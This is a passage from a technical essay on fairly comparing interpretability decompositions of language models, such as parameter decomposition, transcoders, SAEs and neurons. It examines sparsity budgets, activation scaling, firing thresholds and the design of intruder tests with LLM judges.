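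L0 per site counts every firing component equally, whatever its size, so it favours methods whose components are large or act in several places, such as cross-layer transcoders. It also depends on how each method defines firing. If later layers cancel the effect of a transcoder latent, the latent still counts towards L0, but a subcomponent in the same position does not, because its causal importance is close to zero. Evaluators could remove the subcomponents' advantage by counting only latents whose removal changes the model's predictions.

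Methods without built-in sparsity need a cut-off before their L0 is useful. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the neurons with the largest activity values on each token, and they suggest keeping about 50. In the gated MLPs they studied, a strongly active neuron responds to one input direction when its value is positive and another when it is negative, so they counted each neuron as two components. This doubles the width but leaves L0 unchanged.

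Methods with the same average L0 can also spread their active components differently across layers. In Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, 18.9 subcomponents are active per token in the second layer and 92.0 in the fourth. Per-layer transcoders with the same L0 cap in every layer can't shift active components from one layer to another, so matching average L0 gives parameter decomposition an advantage. Letting the cap differ between layers would reduce that advantage.

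### Counting parameters

Active parameters are all the parameters in the components that fire on a token. Under this budget, each component counts in proportion to its size. The table gives component sizes, excluding biases, for Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, which has a residual width of 768 and an MLP width of 3,072.

| Component | Vectors it contains | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | One input and one output vector of 768 | 1,536 |
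| Per-layer transcoder latent | One encoder and one decoder vector of 768 | 1,536 |
| Cross-layer latent starting in layer 1 | One encoder and four decoder vectors of 768 | 3,840 |
| Cross-layer latent starting in layer 4 | One encoder and one decoder vector of 768 | 1,536 |
| Subcomponent of an MLP matrix | One vector of 768 and one of 3,072 | 3,840 |
| Subcomponent of an attention matrix | Two vectors of 768 | 1,536 |

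Forty active subcomponents of MLP matrices contain 40 × 3,840 = 153,600 parameters, the same number as 100 per-layer transcoder latents. If an evaluator instead allows each method 40 active components, the transcoder's components contain only 61,440 parameters, 40 per cent as many.

Counting parameters favours methods with small components, and it is a better measure than L0 only if larger components are harder to understand. The length of a component's vectors makes no difference to someone reading the passages on which it fires. Size matters more to someone tracing how the component affects the rest of the model, because a cross-layer latent with four decoder vectors has four separate effects to check.

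The table counts a transcoder's encoder, which determines which components are active, but leaves out the separate network that does this for parameter decomposition by predicting causal importance. In Bushnaq and colleagues' run, this network takes 27,648 activation values per token, has an internal width of 2,048, and outputs 38,912 importances. If ordinary matrices connect the input and output to that internal width, they alone hold about 136 million parameters, nearly five times the 28 million in the weights being decomposed. The network also uses later tokens and all layers at once, which a transcoder's encoder does not. A person can read the subcomponents without this network, but needs it to know which few of them matter on a new token.

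### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify which components the model used. Picking one out of *k* components takes log₂ *k* bits. Suppose a parameter decomposition has 40 active subcomponents out of 8,192, and a transcoder has 100 active latents out of 32,768. Each subcomponent takes 13 bits to specify and each latent takes 15, for totals of 520 and 1,500 bits. Adding 8 bits for the activity value of each active component raises the totals to 840 and 2,300 bits.

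This assumes that the recipient already has the dictionary. Otherwise the sender must also transmit the active components, which contain 153,600 numbers in both cases. At 8 bits each, that is about 1.2 million bits, so the difference between 840 and 2,300 hardly matters. Description length therefore behaves like L0 when the dictionary is shared and like active parameters when it is not.

Bushnaq and colleagues combine the two situations in a formula that they use to group subcomponents into larger components:

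$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group *i* is causally important, and $r_i$ is the number of rank-one pieces it contains. The weight α sets how heavily a group's contents count relative to its name. A small α favours methods with few active components drawn from a small dictionary, and a large α favours methods with small components.

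The formula doesn't count sending the whole dictionary once, which adds a negligible amount over a large enough dataset. But the dictionary can be large relative to the model. A per-layer transcoder with 32,768 latents has about 50 million parameters, while the MLP it replaces has 4.7 million. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is not the same as a short description of the computation, and that they know of no general way to measure how short a description of the computation is.

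### Reconstruction under three counts

Bushnaq and colleagues compared parameter decomposition with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on their four-layer model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the added cross-entropy loss. The transcoders had about 4,000 or 32,000 latents and used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the number vary between tokens. The averages ranged from 8 to 64.

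No single count is fair to all three methods, so they plotted the added loss against three different counts. The first is the number of active components per module, where a module is a transcoder's encoder or a single weight matrix. The second is the number of active components that contribute to the reconstruction of one MLP's output, which adjusts for the two matrices of an MLP and for cross-layer latents that start in earlier layers. The third is the total number of active parameters. A case with 20 active components in every module shows how much these counts can differ.

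| Count | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active components per module | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Active components per MLP reconstruction | 20 | 50 on average | 40 |
| Total active parameters | 122,880 | 215,040 | 614,400 |

The cross-layer transcoder looks the least sparse when we count per reconstruction, but parameter decomposition does when we count parameters.

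When the transcoders had their standard training on MLP outputs, parameter decomposition added less loss at a given sparsity on all three counts, so the size of its subcomponents can't explain its lead. Unequal training might explain part of it. According to the settings Bushnaq and colleagues list, parameter decomposition was trained on about 13.1 billion tokens and every transcoder on 500 million. Without transcoder runs on more text, it is hard to know whether 500 million was enough.

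The training objectives also differed. Parameter decomposition trains on the model's final predictions, which the added loss also measures. A standard transcoder uses some of its capacity to reconstruct parts of the MLP output that barely affect the predictions.

### The same comparison with matched objectives

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in objectives arguably makes the comparison unfair to transcoders. They therefore trained new transcoders end to end, that is, to preserve the model's final predictions, as parameter decomposition does.

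We have to choose what input each transcoder receives. If all four MLPs are replaced, the transcoder at layer 3 can receive either the altered residual stream, which includes the errors of the transcoders below it, or the clean residual stream from the original model. We can also replace one MLP at a time. A perfect copy of each MLP would do equally well in all three set-ups. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders in each set-up, with 8, 16 or 32 active latents, and tested every transcoder in all three.

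| Method and training set-up | Test set-up | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, altered inputs | Altered inputs | 0.32 at best |
| Per-layer transcoders, altered inputs | Clean inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | Clean inputs | 0.18 at best |
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | Altered inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, one MLP at a time | One MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 |
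| Per-layer transcoders, one MLP at a time | All four MLPs replaced | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Parameter decomposition | Each of the three | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Parameter decomposition loses its lead when transcoders are tested in the set-up they were trained for. With clean inputs and 16 active latents, for example, the per-layer transcoders add 0.23 to the loss and parameter decomposition adds 0.42. The figures for parameter decomposition seem inconsistent with another result in the same paper, where the same rule for choosing subcomponents added only 0.23 when applied to all 24 matrices. The two evaluations presumably differ in some other way.

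Bushnaq and colleagues reply that their method overfits its training objective less. The transcoders add 3 to 20 times as much loss when used outside their own set-up, and cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern. A transcoder trained on altered inputs seems to learn to correct the errors of the transcoders below it, as well as to imitate its own MLP. Subcomponents are less able to do this because they add up to the original weights and pass through the original nonlinearities. On this view, staying faithful to the model leads to a somewhat higher loss.

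The mismatched tests are good evidence that the end-to-end transcoders overfit, but weaker evidence that parameter decomposition is stable because of the kind of component it uses. Parameter decomposition masks subcomponents in a random selection of matrices at each training step, so its training conditions resemble all three tests. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as part of the explanation. Each transcoder was trained under only one of those conditions. If transcoders trained with a randomly chosen set-up at each step became equally stable, that would show that the stability comes from the training rather than the kind of component.

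The two comparisons also involve different transcoders. Locally trained transcoders roughly match the subcomponents on the intruder test. End-to-end transcoders score lower on that test but match or beat the subcomponents on added loss. Combining the better result from each type would not describe any transcoder that was actually trained, so interpretability and behavioural error need to be measured on the same fitted decomposition.

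### What happens when the dictionary grows

As a dictionary gets wider, a broad latent may split into several narrower ones, each for a particular context. This is called feature splitting. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have one latent for every token in its training text. It would then memorise the data without explaining anything.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for splitting by varying the width of each method. They ran parameter decomposition at half, one, two and four times its main capacity of 38,912 subcomponents, and counted the subcomponents that activated at least once per million tokens. The count stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. They tested transcoders at only two widths, and the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

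One argument is that the masking used to train parameter decomposition prevents splitting. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with five narrow copies that all respond to the same input, and marked only one as important. The random multipliers would leave the other four at half strength on average. Ignoring the remainder Δ, the combined output would then be three times as large as it should be, and the model's predictions would change. Transcoder training has no such test, because a latent at zero contributes nothing.

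A geometric check supports the same conclusion, but less convincingly. For each component in a narrower dictionary, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for components in a wider one whose output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of latents had more than one match in the larger. For parameter decomposition, compared at half and four times its main capacity, the figure was 2.7 per cent. But parameter decomposition's subcomponents also recur less from run to run. When only the random seed changed, the average similarity between a subcomponent's output vector and its closest counterpart was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for latents of locally trained per-layer transcoders. Many subcomponents therefore lack even one match above 0.5, which lowers the share with more than one.

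The flat count is better evidence, although its exact level is uncertain. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that the main run uses 9,972 subcomponents, counting those with an average causal importance above one in a million. Causal importance does not exceed 1, so these should all activate at least once per million tokens and belong in the lower count too. The lower count must leave something out, perhaps weak activations or the attention matrices, which transcoders do not cover.

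The experiment also varied only the capacity. In a post accompanying the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say their earlier method showed something like feature splitting when they increased the penalty on causal importance. They traced that result to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importances. Repeating the widening test at several penalty strengths would show whether the count stays flat more generally.

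Evidence from a larger model suggests that many of the latents in a wide transcoder depend on the random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of increasing width on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, keeping 64 latents active. As the width grew from 32,000 to one million, the number of latents with a close match in a run from another seed rose from 9,800 to 22,000, but their share of the dictionary fell from about 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. The unmatched latents may still be meaningful, since each run may find a different part of a very large set of narrow features.

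### Why width is a poor thing to match

At a width of 155,648, the largest in Bushnaq and colleagues' test, parameter decomposition uses fewer than 5 per cent of its slots. A transcoder of the same width that still used nearly all of its slots would have about 20 times as many components in use, so setting the widths equal would not match the two methods for size.

Splitting latents can also raise the average interpretability score without helping people understand more. Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents, and one scores 0.9 while the rest score 0.6, so the average is 0.60. If a wider dictionary splits the easy latent into 50 pieces that also score 0.9 and leaves the rest alone, the average over its 149 latents rises to 0.70. About a third of the latents an evaluator samples at random will then be pieces of the same easy one.

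It makes more sense to choose the width separately for each method and report the number of components in use. Bushnaq and colleagues advise giving parameter decomposition more subcomponents than it needs, but no more than about twice as many. For a transcoder, evaluators can widen the dictionary until its error on held-out text stops improving meaningfully. They then have to match the methods on another budget.

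### Curves and single points

Comparing methods at only one value of a budget can mislead, even if the budget is well chosen. Suppose method A adds 0.40 to the loss at an L0 of 16 and 0.12 at an L0 of 64, while method B adds 0.30 and 0.18. B is better at 16, but A is better at 64. Plotting the added loss over the whole range of L0 shows roughly where the curves cross. The interpretability scores should come from the same fits, since a higher L0 may bring in weaker and vaguer firings.

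TopK transcoders make such curves easy to produce, because the cap sets L0 directly. For neurons, PCA and ICA, evaluators can standardise the values and keep the *k* largest in absolute value on each token. In parameter decomposition, L0 depends indirectly on the strength of a penalty, so each new point needs another full training run. Evaluators can approximate these points without retraining by raising the threshold for causal importance. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, the total loss was 2.94 at a threshold of 0, 2.95 at 0.1 and 3.02 at 0.5. A decomposition trained separately for each point might do better, because this one was not trained to work at several thresholds.

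Plotting the same results against L0 and against active parameters shows whether the ranking depends on which count is used. A study can also match methods on error by comparing how many components or parameters each one needs to keep the added loss below a threshold such as 0.2. This suits people who need a certain level of accuracy and want the simplest decomposition that provides it. If the methods' error ranges do not overlap, they cannot be matched this way, and the study should report that instead of extrapolating.

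Comparing methods at one matched point is enough when the application fixes the budget, such as when an analyst has time to inspect only 30 components per token. It is also enough when a pilot study shows that the curves stay well apart over the range of interest, or when the components are of the same kind and size, as with two SAEs trained on the same site. If one method's decomposition has both lower error and smaller size by every reasonable count, it has the better trade-off of the two tested, but the methods may compare differently at other sizes.

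Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared their own form of parameter decomposition with Bushnaq and colleagues' method on one weight matrix in each of three models. They compared the methods at a single point, with equal widths and a stated L0 of 32. The conditions were fairly favourable for this because all the components were rank-one pieces of the same matrix, so equal numbers of active components also meant equal numbers of active parameters, not counting whatever selects the components. On Gemma 2 2B, Cao and colleagues' method scored 0.62 on the intruder test, and Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.20, which is chance.

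The methods' L0 values may not match exactly. Cao and colleagues found that the older method's penalty was often too weak or too strong, so they wrote an automatic correction to keep L0 near the target of 32. They applied it only to variants with an added training objective, so the original method's L0 may have strayed from 32. A difference in L0 is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a corrected variant still scored only 0.25. They also report that correcting the original method does not change their claims.

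Equal width may also have put the older method at a disadvantage, if that method works best with only modest spare capacity. For the matrix from GPT-2 small, every method had 24,576 components, eight times as many as Bushnaq and colleagues gave a matrix of the same shape in their model. Rerunning the older method at a smaller width, and reporting the measured L0 and the number of components in use for every method, would show how much of the gap remains.

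## Making activation values comparable

Any budget based on active components, and any test in which a judge reads passages, needs a rule for when a component is active. These rules use activation values, whose size depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### Why raw magnitudes have no shared meaning

A latent adds its activity value times its decoder vector to the reconstruction. For any positive number *c*,

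$$z_i\,d_i = (c\,z_i)\left(\frac{d_i}{c}\right)$$

so multiplying the value by *c* and dividing the vector by *c* leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With ReLU latents, anyone can make this change after training. Multiplying a latent's encoder row and bias by *c* raises its activity value by that factor on every token, and dividing its decoder vector by *c* cancels the effect.

Suppose latent A has an activation value of 2 at some token and a decoder vector of length 3, while latent B has a value of 6 and a decoder vector of length 1. Each adds a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction, but B's value is three times as large as A's. An evaluator who counted values above 4 as firings would count B but not A.

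Some training recipes remove this freedom by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. Others don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their JumpReLU transcoders with a penalty on the product of activity and decoder length, which leaves the length itself free. The neurons of gated MLPs can also be rescaled. Such a neuron computes

$$a = \sigma(p)\,q$$

where *p* and *q* are the dot products of the input with two weight vectors, called the gate and up vectors. Doubling the up vector and halving the neuron's output vector changes every activity value and none of the model's predictions. In parameter decomposition, $u_c$ and $v_c$ can trade length in the same way.

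### Scaling, ranking and binary firing

The most direct fix is to multiply each activity value by the length of the component's output vector, which gives 6 for both A and B. Bushnaq and colleagues define subcomponent activation this way because their method doesn't fix the length of either of a subcomponent's two vectors.

The product measures how much a component writes at its own site, but vector lengths differ between sites. A contribution of length 6 is 30 per cent as long as a residual-stream vector of length 20 but only 3 per cent as long as one of length 200. Dividing by the length of the target vector makes layers easier to compare, though it doesn't show whether later layers use the contribution. Two components can also write vectors of length 6 in opposite directions, which cancel out. For a cross-layer latent, the evaluator has to choose how to combine several decoder vectors.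 If their lengths are 1, 2 and 2, adding the lengths gives 5, but concatenating the vectors gives one of length 3.

Preprocessing can also put the output vectors in different coordinates. The Gemma Scope collection includes transcoders for Gemma 3 that predict the MLP's output after an extra normalisation step. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to divide each entry of the decoder vectors by the corresponding normalisation weight before comparing them with neurons. Liu and Han normalise each row, so the same ICA score, converted back to the model's own scale, represents a contribution 30 times as large on a vector of length 300 as on one of length 10.

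Ranks avoid most of these problems because multiplying a component's values by a positive number never changes their order. But the evaluator has to say which tokens the ranking includes. If a latent fires on 0.2 per cent of tokens, its median firing is at the 99.9th percentile of all tokens. If a neuron is nonzero on almost every token, its median nonzero value is near the 50th percentile, so comparing the two medians would mean comparing an unusual event with an ordinary one. Ranks also hide differences in strength, since the highest value of a component that barely varies gets the same rank as the highest value of a component that reaches 50 times its usual level.

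Binary firing records only whether a component is on. For ReLU latents with a threshold of zero, it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. ICA scores and gated neuron activations, which can be positive or negative, are almost never exactly zero, so they need a different threshold.

### Splitting components by sign

The formula for a gated neuron shows why its positive and negative values respond to different inputs. If *p* is large, σ(*p*) is close to *p*, and the neuron's value is roughly *pq*. The input direction that changes this value fastest is then approximately

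$$\nabla_x a \approx q\,w_{\text{gate}} + p\,w_{\text{up}}$$

When *p* and *q* are similar in size, this direction is close to $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ for positive *q* and $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ for negative *q*. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that large activity values mostly occur when *p* is positive, and that *q* is then positive about as often as negative. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average directions roughly matched the prediction. The gate and up vectors are nearly orthogonal in the models Shabalin and Piotrowski surveyed, and they report that the sum and the difference are also nearly orthogonal. A neuron's positive and negative sides therefore respond to nearly unrelated directions and push the MLP's output in opposite ways.

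If an evaluator ranks such a neuron's passages by absolute value, the judge sees a mixture of passages from both sides. The neuron then resembles the earlier component with two unrelated topics, for which even a judge that recognises every topic finds the intruder in only 75 per cent of trials. Treating each side as a separate component could raise each side's score to 100 per cent without changing the neuron.

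ICA directions and subcomponents need the same treatment, but their signs are arbitrary. Reversing an ICA direction reverses all its scores and fits the data equally well, and reversing both vectors of a subcomponent leaves its matrix unchanged. Comparing the positive side of a component in one run with the positive side of its counterpart in another is therefore meaningless, though the difference between the two sides of one component is real. When Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label their subcomponents, they explained this convention in the prompt and included both the causal importance and the signed activation at each firing. For scoring, an evaluator could split each subcomponent by the sign of its activation, using only the tokens on which it is causally important.

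Splitting can also unfairly lower the score of a method whose components are mostly one-sided. Suppose 95 per cent of an ICA component's strong values are positive, and its positive side scores 0.9 and its negative side 0.3. The plain average is 0.6, but weighting each side by its number of strong values gives 0.87. The weighted figure better describes what someone would find when reading the component's strong values, because the plain average gives equal weight to a side that contains only 5 per cent of them. GELU neurons have no useful negative side to score, because their values barely go below zero.

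### Deciding when a dense component fires

Dividing each component's values by their standard deviation puts them in the same units but doesn't equalize their firing densities. Values from a Gaussian distribution are more than three standard deviations above the mean on 0.13 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.72 per cent for a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. ICA finds directions with non-Gaussian values, so a common threshold in standard deviations would make its more distinctive components fire more often.

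Using one absolute threshold for a whole model works even less well. In the Qwen 3 models that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the activity value needed to rank among a layer's *k* largest grew about tenfold from early to late layers. They instead fix *k* at 32, 64 or 128, so the threshold adjusts to each layer's scale.

But within a layer, top-*k* selection still depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron. Doubling a neuron's up vector and halving its output vector could move it into the top 64 without changing what the model computes. Multiplying each value by the length of the neuron's output vector before ranking fixes this. Top-*k* selection also makes a neuron's firing depend on the values of the other neurons. For example, a neuron with the value 3 fires on a token where the cut-off is 2.5 but not on one where it is 4, even if the neuron's input is identical.

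Evaluators can instead give each component its own threshold, set so that the component fires on a chosen share of tokens. This equalises density but lets the number of active components vary from token to token. Evaluators usually can't equalise both L0 and density, because average density is L0 divided by the number of components, which usually differs between methods. If ICA returns 768 directions and the evaluator splits each into a positive and a negative side, keeping 20 of the 1,536 sides per token gives an average density of 1.3 per cent. An SAE with 16,384 latents and the same L0 has an average density of 0.12 per cent.

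### Causal importance and local activation

Parameter decomposition gives each subcomponent two activity values, an activation and a causal importance, and these can rank subcomponents in opposite orders. Suppose that, at the same token, subcomponent A has an activation of 8 and a causal importance of 0.02, while subcomponent B has an activation of 0.5 and a causal importance of 0.9. Activation ranks A higher, even though the model's prediction depends on B and A can be removed with little effect.

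Local activation is the right quantity for finding which inputs a piece of the weights responds to, and causal importance is the right one for finding which pieces a particular output depends on. Bushnaq and colleagues expect far more interactions than important ones because features in superposition have overlapping directions, so an input that contains one feature also produces small dot products with subcomponents that read other features.

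Subcomponents can also have high importance without having a large net effect. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel exactly, so that removing both has no effect. Removing only one would still change the output. The method requires that any selection of unimportant subcomponents can be removed without changing the output, so both must count as important.

The network that predicts causal importance also uses later tokens, so passages cut off at the firing token could leave out the reason for a high importance. Bushnaq and colleagues showed 20 tokens on each side of the firing token for their labels.

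A transcoder latent's activity value is always local. When an intruder test uses causal importance for subcomponents and activity for latents, part of the difference in scores may arise because causal importance measures whether a component is needed, while activity measures only whether it is present. To separate this effect from differences between the methods, an evaluator could run the test once with local values for both methods and once with causal values for both. In the causal version, latents would have to pass the removal test suggested earlier for counting L0.

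Cao and colleagues combine the two kinds of value in what they call a component's contribution:

$$e_{t,c} = g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)$$

Here $g_{t,c}$ is the causal importance of component *c* at token *t*. If *g* is always 0 or 1, the contribution equals the dot product where *g* is 1 and zero elsewhere. Comparing components still requires multiplying the contribution by the length of $u_c$. The meaning of *g* also varies between methods. In Cao and colleagues' own decomposition, it comes from a sparse encoder trained to reconstruct activations and the matrix's output, so a value of 1 does not indicate that the model's final prediction needs the component.

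### The cut-off at 0.1

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the intruder test on per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and subcomponents, choosing intruders with similar activation densities. For the subcomponents, they used causal importance in place of activation strength and tried several cut-offs. The subcomponents' scores improved sharply once importances below 0.1 no longer counted as firing. The rough parity with locally trained transcoders mentioned earlier was measured at that cut-off, so it depends on the choice of threshold.

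Bushnaq and colleagues justify the cut-off on the grounds that it has little effect on the model's predictions, raising the loss from 2.94 to 2.95. They also express each loss as the percentage of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached that loss. By this measure, the cut-off lowers performance from 11.8 to 11.3 per cent, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 lowers it to 8.0 per cent.

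This is good evidence that removing the weak firings together has little effect on average performance. The result is unsurprising, because an importance of 0.05 already means that the subcomponent can shrink to 5 per cent of its strength without changing the output, so removing the last 5 per cent should rarely matter.

An average loss can also miss effects that are rare or that cancel out. If the weak firings mattered only on one token in 1,000, and removing them raised the loss there by 1, the average would rise by 0.001, too little to show at two decimal places. Removing them might help on some tokens and hurt on others. A stricter test would be to measure the KL divergence between the two versions and look at the tokens where it is largest.

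More seriously, only the subcomponents had their weak firings filtered by such a rule. Transcoder latents may also be vaguer when they fire weakly. A fairer procedure would raise every method's threshold until its added loss grew by the same small amount, say 0.01, and then repeat the intruder test. If the transcoders improved as much as the subcomponents did, the subcomponents would again score lower. If the transcoders hardly changed, the two methods would still score about the same, and the cut-off would have removed noise specific to causal importance.

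The evaluator should also use the same threshold for every number that describes the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues count every importance above zero to get their figure of 205 active subcomponents per token, but they use a default cut-off of 0.01 for grouping and 0.1 for labels and intruder scores. Applying 0.1 throughout would raise the loss by 0.01 and lower L0, which would probably make the method compare more favourably. It would also exclude any subcomponent whose importance never exceeds 0.1. The evaluator should report how many are excluded, since removing the worst ones could raise the average score.

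A different threshold might also partly explain why Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored so low in Cao and colleagues' comparison, where it was at chance on Gemma 2 2B. Cao and colleagues count a component as firing whenever its causal importance is above zero. If their intruder test used that definition, it included the weak firings that lowered scores in the original work. Rescoring the same components with a threshold of 0.1 would settle the question with little extra work.

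### Strong firings and the whole range

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the choice of firings changes how sign-split neurons compare with Gemma Scope transcoder latents at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In each trial, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten passages for one component and ten for another, then decided which of the two a further passage belonged to. Random guessing would be right half the time. They ran 500 trials per setting and drew the passages for both methods from the same 10 million tokens.

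In one version, the ten passages were those with the component's highest activity values. In the other, they sorted the component's passages by peak value, divided them into ten equal groups and took one passage from each. Neurons scored about as well as latents on the passages with the highest values, but their scores fell noticeably relative to the latents' when the passages came from the whole range.

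When examples are sampled from groups with equal numbers of firings, most of them are fairly weak firings. If the values above the threshold fall off exponentially, with an average excess of 1, half exceed the threshold by less than 0.7 and only a tenth by more than 2.3. The whole-range result therefore mainly reflects weaker firings, and the threshold determines how weak they can be. For neurons, the threshold depends on *k*, and a larger *k* admits weaker firings.

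The two methods also had very different densities. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neuron sides per layer, so keeping 64 per token gives an average density of 0.31 per cent. In the sparser of the two Gemma Scope transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski evaluated at this layer, an average of 47 of the roughly 175,000 latents in use fire on each token, a density of 0.027 per cent. Over 10 million tokens, an average neuron side would fire about 31,000 times and an average latent about 2,700 times. Ten top passages would represent the highest 0.03 per cent of the neuron side's firings and the highest 0.4 per cent of the latent's. The neurons' higher density therefore helps them in the test on top passages and hurts them in the whole-range test.

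Some latents are nearly copies of individual neurons. Among latents whose encoder and decoder closely match one neuron, the median latent fires about a third as often as its neuron does under top-32 selection. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the neuron's value on tokens where the matched latent fired with its value on tokens where the latent didn't. They used pairs at layers 20 and 25, chosen by the similarity of their output vectors. For the median pair, the neuron's value was higher on the token where the latent fired in more than 99 per cent of comparisons. Such a latent is nearly the same neuron with a stricter threshold, so if the neuron scores worse over its whole range, its extra firings may be the reason.

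A useful follow-up would sample passages from the same range of activation ranks in both methods, for example from each component's 1,000 strongest activations. If the gap closed, the threshold would explain it. If neurons still scored lower, the difference would have to come from the components themselves.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's wider activity forms several coherent clusters. In one example, Gemma used three polysemantic neurons when translating the Russian word for "red". Some transcoder latents combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to that colour.

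The relevant version of the test depends on how someone plans to use the components. Someone who inspects only the strongest firings loses little by using neurons. But explaining predictions with all 64 active neurons per token requires interpreting the weaker firings too, so the lower score matters for that use.

### Why firing density has to match

Firing density affects whether an evaluator can build a test for a component. An intruder test needs a passage on which the component doesn't fire. If firings are independent and the density is *p*, a 32-token passage has no firings with probability $(1-p)^{32}$.

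| Firing density | Probability of no firing in 32 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.00001 |

At a density of 0.001, almost any random passage can serve as the intruder, but at 0.3 the evaluator would have to search about 90,000 passages to find one. Two attention subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues studied are causally important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens. Together they direct attention to recent tokens, and removing one greatly reduced that attention. An intruder test would have to leave both out, although the model relies on them almost constantly. Raising the threshold would make them testable, but the test would then examine only when they are unusually important.

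Real firings come in clusters, so more passages contain no firing than the table shows. If a component fires on every token of 30 per cent of documents and nowhere else, 70 per cent of passages contain no firing. But those passages all come from other kinds of document, so a judge could pick out the intruder by its general subject without noticing what the component responds to. Evaluators should count the available passages directly and check that they resemble the passages with firings in topic and format.

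Density also changes how many highlighted tokens the judge sees in the remaining passages. If firings are independent, a passage with at least one firing has about ten highlighted tokens at a density of 0.3 and usually one at 0.001. Methods with different mixtures of densities can therefore receive different average scores even if their components are equally interpretable at any given density. Suppose rare components score 0.8 and frequent ones 0.6 in both methods. If 80 per cent of one method's components are rare and 40 per cent of the other's, the averages are 0.76 and 0.68. Comparing scores within bands of similar density removes this gap. The overall averages are still worth reporting, because a tendency to produce frequent components may be a real property of the method.

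Matching also matters when the intruder comes from a passage on which some other component fires. It is natural to choose a component of similar density, but "similar" needs a definition. An absolute tolerance of 0.05 works fairly well for a component with a density of 0.3, since its match must have a density between 0.25 and 0.35. For a component with a density of 0.001, the same tolerance allows anything from a component that almost never fires to one that fires 51 times as often.

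For rare components, such a tolerance excludes almost no candidates. The SAE from the first section has 16,384 latents with an average density of 0.002. At most 3.9 per cent of them can have a density above 0.051, because a larger share would alone push the average above 0.002. At least 96 per cent of the latents therefore count as a match for a latent with a density of 0.001. If the highlights in the intruder mark the other component's firings, a match with a density of 0.05 would show about two highlighted tokens where the genuine passages usually show one, and the judge could identify the intruder from that difference alone.

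A tolerance expressed as a ratio suits rare components better. If densities had to be within a factor of two, a component with a density of 0.001 could only be matched with one between 0.0005 and 0.002. The same rule would allow a match between 0.15 and 0.6 for a density of 0.3, so frequent components need the absolute limit as well. Applying a ratio also requires enough text to estimate the densities. In 10,000 tokens, a component with a density of 0.001 fires about ten times, give or take three. Reducing that error to 10 per cent takes about 100,000 tokens, and more when firings cluster.

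## Choosing examples, explainers and judges

Once every method has a firing rule, evaluators can score the components. Suppose the transcoder latent for Polish surnames fires on one token in 20,000. Its score depends on how evaluators sample components, choose passages, and set up the explainer and the judge. Some of these choices affect the score of an ICA component or a subcomponent differently.

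### Drawing the components

The simplest approach gives every component the same chance of selection. The average score then estimates how interpretable a random entry in the dictionary is. But someone who explains predictions meets a latent that fires on one token in 50 about 400 times as often as the surname latent. To reflect this, evaluators can weight each component's score $s_i$ by its firing density $p_i$:

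$$S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The density-weighted average is the expected score of the component behind a randomly chosen firing. Suppose a dictionary has 900 rare components, each with a density of 0.0001 and a score of 0.8, and 100 frequent ones, each with a density of 0.01 and a score of 0.6. The uniform average is 0.78 and the weighted average is 0.62.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also take the strength of firing into account. They weight each latent by its dominance, which is its share of the total activity on a token, averaged over tokens:

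$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}$$

In the SAEs examined, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activity on a token, and over 30 per cent in some SAEs. The most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable than the rest, so a uniform average over latents makes these SAEs look more interpretable than they are in use. Before applying this formula to several methods, an evaluator should multiply each activity value by the length of the component's output vector.

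The uniform average suits someone who wants to browse a dictionary, while a weighted one suits someone who wants to explain predictions. A uniform sample gives a poor estimate of the weighted average. If evaluators drew 200 components from the dictionary above, as many as Cao and colleagues tested per method, about 20 would be frequent, and those 20 would carry 92 per cent of the weight. Drawing 100 frequent components and 100 others, then reweighting, gives a much steadier weighted average but a moderately less steady uniform one.

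### Components that drop out

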